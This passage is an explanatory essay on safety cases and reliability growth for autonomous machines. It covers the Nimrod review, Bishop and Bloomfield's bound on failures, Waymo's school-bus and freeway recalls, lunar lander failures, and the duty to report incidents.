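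Besides careless work, the review criticized safety cases written to give the desired answer and "self-fulfilling prophesies" that confirm safety instead of uncovering risks, according to the list of faults reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. On this view, the task itself is part of the problem, because engineers who are asked to show that an aircraft is safe will look for evidence that it is.

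Even a large amount of evidence that a system is safe can be weak if a dangerous system would usually produce the same evidence. Suppose a reviewer considers an aircraft equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If safe aircraft pass a certain check 99 percent of the time and dangerous ones 95 percent of the time, a pass raises the chance that this one is safe from 50 to only 51 percent. Passing a harder check, which 90 percent of safe aircraft and 10 percent of dangerous ones pass, would raise it from 50 to 90 percent. A record that everyone followed the right procedure is usually weak evidence, like the first check.

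Defenders of safety cases can point to the same review. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a safety case written with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech to the nuclear industry that the review had proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "Risk Cases". A new name alone would probably change little, but it would at least make clear that the writers should look for danger.

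### Can a safety case resist its writers?

One remedy is independent review. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outside experts check each safety case and that a public body keep the approved versions. However, the Nimrod's safety case was flawed even though the project had an independent adviser. Haddon-Cave also criticized auditors for tending to examine how a safety case was produced and not whether it was right. Reviewers therefore need access to the machine and its data, and enough time to run their own tests.

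A company could measure how good its reviewers are by planting errors for them to find, which serve the same purpose as the marked fish in the earlier estimate of missed hazards. If the reviewers find seven of ten planted errors and 14 genuine ones, and they found the same 70% of both kinds, there are about 20 genuine errors in total and about six remain. As with hazards, the estimate is too low if the genuine errors are harder to find than the planted ones.

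Using defeaters addresses the Nimrod criticism more directly, since it makes raising doubts part of the work. Defeaters work best if the people who raise them are not penalised for delaying a launch, because a team under pressure to finish can look for weak defeaters just as it can look for favourable evidence.

The third remedy is to update the safety case while the machine is in use. Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. One checks during operation whether the learned component still meets its requirements, and can switch the machine to another mode if it does not. The other checks whether the requirements are still the right ones. In one of their examples, doctors were using an AI system to help diagnose prostate cancer when a hazard appeared that the original analysis had missed. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.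 The team revised its hazard analysis.

Updating the safety case is especially important for AI because the product can change after approval. Lee and colleagues note that a company may build on another firm's model, and that firm can change it without notice, so the safety case would describe a system that no longer exists. Updates made in response to accidents come too late for the first victims, so operators also need to notice near misses. If a delivery robot starts crossing on red and no vehicle comes, its operator should treat sub-claim 1 as in doubt even though nobody was hurt.

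On balance, a safety case is worth writing because developers have to state assumptions such as the one about low sun. But it is weak evidence of safety if nobody has seriously tried to prove it wrong.

### What the rules require in December 2026

Two documents give developers detailed advice on safety cases, but both are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. UL 4600, first published by the standards company UL in 2020, requires a safety case for a machine that drives without human supervision, an independent assessment, and measurements during use that could show a claim to be false. It does not set a number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, is a publicly available specification (PAS), a step short of a full international standard. It covers AI in road vehicles and calls for an argument, with evidence, that the AI parts are safe enough.

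The legal requirements depend on the machine and the place:

| Machine | Main requirement before use | Who judges safety |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi in California | State permits to drive without a human and to carry paying passengers | State agencies, using the company's documents |
| Robotaxi in the EU | Approval of the vehicle type and its driving system | A national approval authority |
| Pavement robot in the EU | Risk assessment, technical file and CE mark, plus local traffic rules | Usually the manufacturer |
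| Lunar lander launched from the US | Launch licence and payload review | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for public safety only |

In the US, robotaxi manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and lights rather than how well the software drives. Regulators can order a recall later, and states decide whether driverless cars may operate. The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, and they include an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

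The United Nations has been preparing a broader regulation. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft and sent it forward for a vote in June. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer and reports on performance in use. UN vehicle rules take at least six months to come into force after adoption. The rule on automated lane keeping, for example, passed in June 2020 and took effect in January 2021. The new regulation is therefore very unlikely to bind anyone before the start of 2027. It would not apply in the US, which is not part of the 1958 agreement between countries to accept each other's vehicle approvals.

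In the EU, a slow delivery robot that travels on pavements generally counts as machinery. As of December 2026, the 2006 Machinery Directive still applies, but the new Machinery Regulation is due to replace it on 20 January 2027. The Regulation requires manufacturers to consider how a machine's behaviour may change as it learns. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines must also let a supervisor remotely receive information from the machine and stop it or move it to safety.

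An outside body will have to assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". Most networks stop learning before the robot goes on sale, and it is debatable whether the requirement covers them. If it does not, the manufacturer may be able to do the assessment. In the US, states and cities set the rules, which often limit a robot's weight and speed but do not usually require a safety case.

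**Uncrewed landers.** The FAA licenses launches and returns to Earth, not landings on the Moon. Its main limit is 0.0001 expected public casualties per launch, or an average of one casualty per 10,000 launches. The risk to any one person must not exceed one in a million per launch. The FAA also reviews the payload for dangers to public safety, property, national security and foreign policy.

None of these checks covers whether the lander will reach the Moon's surface intact. Nobody lives on the Moon, so a lander with a 50 percent chance of crashing there adds no more to the casualty estimate than one with a 5 percent chance. Customers, insurers and investors can demand better odds in their contracts, but they may also knowingly accept a higher risk of a crash in return for a lower price. A launch licence is therefore evidence that the rocket is unlikely to hurt people on Earth, but not that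 the lander's altitude estimate is right.

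## Whether fixing failures makes the next one less likely

If engineers repair each fault in a machine the first time it causes a failure in service, failures should become rarer. Bishop and Bloomfield calculated how much rarer in the worst case in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996).

### The worst case for software under repair

Suppose a fault causes failures at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour, until engineers remove it. The chance that it survives *T* hours of use is e^(−*rT*), so after that time its expected contribution to the failure rate is

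*r* × e^(−*rT*)

If *r* is large, engineers have almost certainly found the fault already. If *r* is small, the fault is probably still there but rarely causes trouble. The worst rate lies in between, where the derivative (1 − *rT*)e^(−*rT*) equals zero. This happens at *r* = 1/*T*, and the contribution is then 1/(e*T*). No fault can contribute more than that, whatever its rate, so *N* faults together contribute at most

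*N*/(e*T*)

With 100 faults and 1,000,000 hours of use, the limit is 100/2,718,000, or about 0.000037 failures an hour (one every 27,000 hours). The table shows how a single fault's contribution depends on its rate.

| The fault causes a failure once in | Chance it survives a million hours | Expected failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 1 million hours | 37% | 368 |
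| 10 million hours | 90% | 90 |

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with failure records from several programs, including telephone exchange software. The exchanges were sometimes more than ten times as reliable as the bound required. However, the researchers estimated *N* by adding half to the number of faults already known, which a forecaster could not do at the time of release.

The bound also falls slowly, because halving it takes twice as many hours of use. For software with 100 faults, the bound would fall to one failure in a billion hours after about 37 billion hours of use.

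### What the bound assumes

The calculation assumes that engineers repair a fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure, that repairs add no new faults, and that people keep using the software in the same way. Bishop and Bloomfield calculated that if a fault has to cause five failures before anyone diagnoses it, the bound is five times as high. A fault introduced by a repair has had no time to cause a failure, so its *T* starts at zero. They argue that over a long enough period, such departures from the assumptions matter less and the original bound is roughly right again.

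That offers little reassurance just after a major change of use. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives the example of a program with three equally long pieces of code. One piece always runs, and each run also uses one of the other two. If testers use the second piece 99 percent of the time and the third 1 percent, but customers use them equally, the third piece runs 50 times as often as it did in testing, and the reliability bound for the whole program becomes 17 times worse.

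Learned components add a further difficulty, because nobody can count the faults in a neural network, and retraining it to correct one mistake can change its other answers. The network may also have a great many tiny weaknesses. Bishop and Bloomfield note that repairs would never improve a program with infinitely many, infinitely small faults. Repairs would also do little for a program with a very large but finite number of small faults. Suppose 100,000 rare street scenes each cause a failure once in 100 million hours, for a total of one failure every 1,000 hours. After a million hours, engineers would have seen and repaired about 1,000 of these weaknesses, and the failure rate would have fallen by 1 percent.

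### Waymo and the school buses

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users intend to do. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, some cars that were stopping for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo describes this in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator NHTSA. The update had created a dangerous interaction with an older feature, contrary to the assumption that changes add no new faults.

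Waymo's monitoring detected the first such event on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October. They updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions. It filed the recall in December, after the repair. A recall here is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) corrected an earlier version that said a later recall was taking cars off the road.

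Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But school officials in Austin, Texas, pointed to at least three illegal passings after the update, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Waymo made its claim within three weeks of finishing the update. Twelve citations in about seven weeks is 1.7 a week. At that rate, by the testing bound, it would take about 18 school weeks without a citation to show that the update had cut citations by 90 percent.

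On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the repair had worked. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The repair may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty version was in wide use for about two months and the repaired one for almost a year. If there were 20 incidents before the repair and 30 after it, for example, the monthly rate fell from 10 to about 2.5. The public version of NHTSA's document does not show the total, so outsiders cannot compare the actual rates.

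Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That period covers roughly 20 school weeks, long enough to suggest a large improvement, although a car can pass a bus without being cited. Later changes may have contributed more to the improvement than the November 2025 repair did.

That repair removed only one of the reasons a Waymo car might pass a school bus. In January 2026, one passed a bus in Austin because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. To prevent all such failures, Waymo would need a rule against passing that applies whatever the car's reason for moving, and the car would still have to recognise the bus and its signals correctly.

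### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. A major change of use like this makes Bishop's original bound unreliable. The table draws on Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and, for the later filing, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

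| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned roadworks in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars learned of and responded to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, filed a recall and updated the software |
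| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Under review |
| 9 November | Three more incidents | Left freeways nationwide after a ban in California, then filed a second recall |

The April measures mainly suited the April cases, in which the roadworks were planned and Waymo could have known about them in advance. They did not stop its cars from driving between cones a month later. Waymo said the construction-zone failures happened because its software sometimes did not recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

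The June repair was broader, a serious attempt to deal with the whole class of failures. It improved recognition, changed the priorities, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Remote staff could also help more. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, but cars were entering closed lanes again by October. Without the number of freeway miles, we cannot tell whether they did so less often than in spring.

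The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. It is therefore unrealistic to assume that a fault in a fleet that shares software will be repaired before it causes a second failure.

In mid-November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record, its reasons included cars entering construction zones near Burlingame and a car that tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from its cars entering closed lanes. It was still working on a remedy when it filed the second freeway recall on 19 November.

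Staying off freeways removes the whole class of failures, but only while the cars stay off them. Waymo had used a similar stopgap in spring, when its cars sometimes slowed for a flooded lane on a faster road but did not stop. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement of that recall, Waymo tightened the weather limits on driving and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent repair.

The other recall of 19 November concerned people directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November. If the software dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, the fault resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software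 discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. A fix for this whole class of failures would make the car remember any instruction until someone cancels it. It is unclear from Waymo's public statement whether the update does this.

### How many cars

Reports of these recalls give several different numbers of vehicles, mostly because each filing covers a different group at a different time.

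| Filing | Vehicles | Group |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth-generation driving system with the faulty software |
| Flooded lanes, May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generations |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth generation, able to drive on freeways with nobody at the wheel |
| School-bus query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Vehicles covered by NHTSA's review |
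| Closed lanes and manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 in each | Fifth and sixth generations, apparently the whole driverless fleet |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count many cars several times. The Machine Record mentions one report that the November recalls covered 3,871 vehicles, but that figure comes from the June filing. The query covers 172 fewer vehicles than the recall it concerns, perhaps because Waymo had retired some of the cars.

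### What lander companies carried forward

Landers give engineers far less to learn from. For a machine that makes separate attempts, Bishop's version of the bound limits each fault's contribution after *T* attempts to

(1/(*T* + 1)) × (*T*/(*T* + 1))^*T*

After two attempts, the bound for each fault is 4/27, or about 15 percent. Seven faults would bring the total above 100 percent, so the bound is useless for predicting a company's third landing.

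ispace did repair what went wrong on its first mission. Its software corrections worked on the second, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025), and the company pointed out that the craft came down very close to its target. But late rangefinder readings doomed the landing. For its next missions, ispace planned to spend about $10 million more on sensors and testing. It also planned to use a larger lander, and a new design brings faults that the first two flights could not have revealed.

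The extra checks Intuitive Machines added after its first mission dealt only with the rangefinder's switch, not with the noise that spoiled the second landing. For the third mission, technology chief Tim Crain told Aerospace America, the lander is to make 12 orbits instead of three before descending, so that engineers have more time to calibrate its lasers, and to carry a much larger library of crater maps. It is also to have rangefinders from two suppliers. These changes should help even with altimeter problems that nobody has yet identified.

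Intuitive Machines also planned to test the new rangefinders on an aeroplane and a helicopter. Similar tests before the second mission did not prevent the noise problem, so another successful test would be limited evidence that the new rangefinders will work during a landing.

Whether these companies repeated a failure depends on how broadly the failure is defined. The causes differed, but in all four landings the craft lacked a reliable altitude estimate when it needed one. A team may prevent the next failure too if it works out how the lander could survive without the instrument that failed, instead of only finding the fault and repairing it.

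A crash can also hide faults in systems that would have operated later. If a lander hits the surface too fast, the crash doesn't fairly test how its legs would handle a normal touchdown. Crain said his team was re-examining the rest of the landing to avoid solving one problem "only to be bit by one that's hidden behind it".

### Who has to report a failure

Engineers can only repair failures they know about, and other companies can only learn from those that somebody discloses. In the US, the duty to report depends on the machine:

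| Machine | What operators generally have to report | What the duty usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Crashes, to NHTSA | Traffic violations without a crash |
| Pavement robot | No national scheme, though some cities require reports as a condition of a permit | Most incidents elsewhere |
| Drone | Accidents with serious injury or significant damage, to aviation authorities | Minor crashes and most near misses |
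| Commercial spacecraft | Launch mishaps, to the FAA | A failed landing on the Moon |

A mandatory crash report prompted the Waymo investigation recorded in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The first school-bus case produced no such report because the car hit nobody. It had driven around the front of a stopped bus in Atlanta, close to children who were getting off. A media report prompted that investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The regulator reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done this before. Austin's school district then documented 19 cases of its own, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

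California closed part of this gap in July 2026, when its police gained the power to issue a notice to the manufacturer if a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The public learns about failures of private lunar landers largely from what the companies choose to publish. ispace and Intuitive Machines explained their failures in some detail, partly because customers and investors wanted to know.

Near misses are valuable because they are more common than accidents. Suppose a fault produces *k* incidents for every accident, and engineers repair it after the first incident of any kind. The chance that it survives falls to e^(−*krT*), where *r* is now the fault's accident rate, and the most it can contribute to the overall accident rate falls from 1/(e*T*) to 1/(*k*e*T*). If a robot crosses on red ten times for each time a vehicle is coming, noticing every such crossing lowers the bound as much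 as having ten times the experience would.

The hard part is noticing failures. To find a misread red light, for example, an operator has to compare the robot's record with another source, such as the signal's timing data. Companies also have a reason not to report failures if every report brings a penalty. Aviation deals with this through a confidential system run by NASA, which pilots have used since 1976 to report their own mistakes. The US aviation regulator usually does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly. Drone operators can use the system too, but robotaxi and pavement robot companies have no equivalent of similar standing.

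### Learning at the public's risk

Supporters of fixing failures after deployment can argue that some failures are too rare to find any other way, and that delaying deployment can cause harm. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, so keeping them off city streets until every fault was fixed would probably have led to more injuries. Engineers can also use one car's failure to improve the whole fleet, whereas human drivers learn little from each other's mistakes.

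The objection is that the people exposed to the remaining failures are often not the ones who benefit. Children leaving a school bus and workers repairing a freeway did not order a robotaxi, and the passengers who fell on the bus in Tallinn did not order the robot's delivery. A low average crash rate does not fully answer this objection, because a company can lower the total risk while adding a new danger for a particular group.

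Fleet growth also weakens the supporters' case. Waymo's total driverless distance rose from 100 million miles in July 2025 to 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. If all the assumptions held, the bound on failures per mile would have fallen by 63 percent. But if a fleet's weekly mileage grows as fast as its total, the bound on failures per week does not fall.

Learning from failures in service is easiest to justify when they could not reasonably have been found earlier. That is hard to claim for failures involving school buses, which are a predictable sight on American streets. Testing the August 2025 release on many recorded or simulated school-bus encounters would probably have exposed the problem.

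It is also weak when a small restriction would protect people while engineers check a repair. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the usual pick-up and drop-off times. If that meant four hours on each of 180 school days, the cars would have lost about 8 percent of the hours in a year, and almost all of the risk to children would have been avoided. In a November 2025 email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to.

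A restriction also deprives companies of the experience that would show whether a repair works. They can get some of it back by testing with trained drivers on board, testing on closed roads, or running new software in human-driven cars without letting it steer. These methods are slower and more expensive than ordinary service, but the company pays most of that cost. Learning from failures is much easier to justify with lunar landers because their crashes endanger no bystanders, but landers also get the fewest chances to do it.
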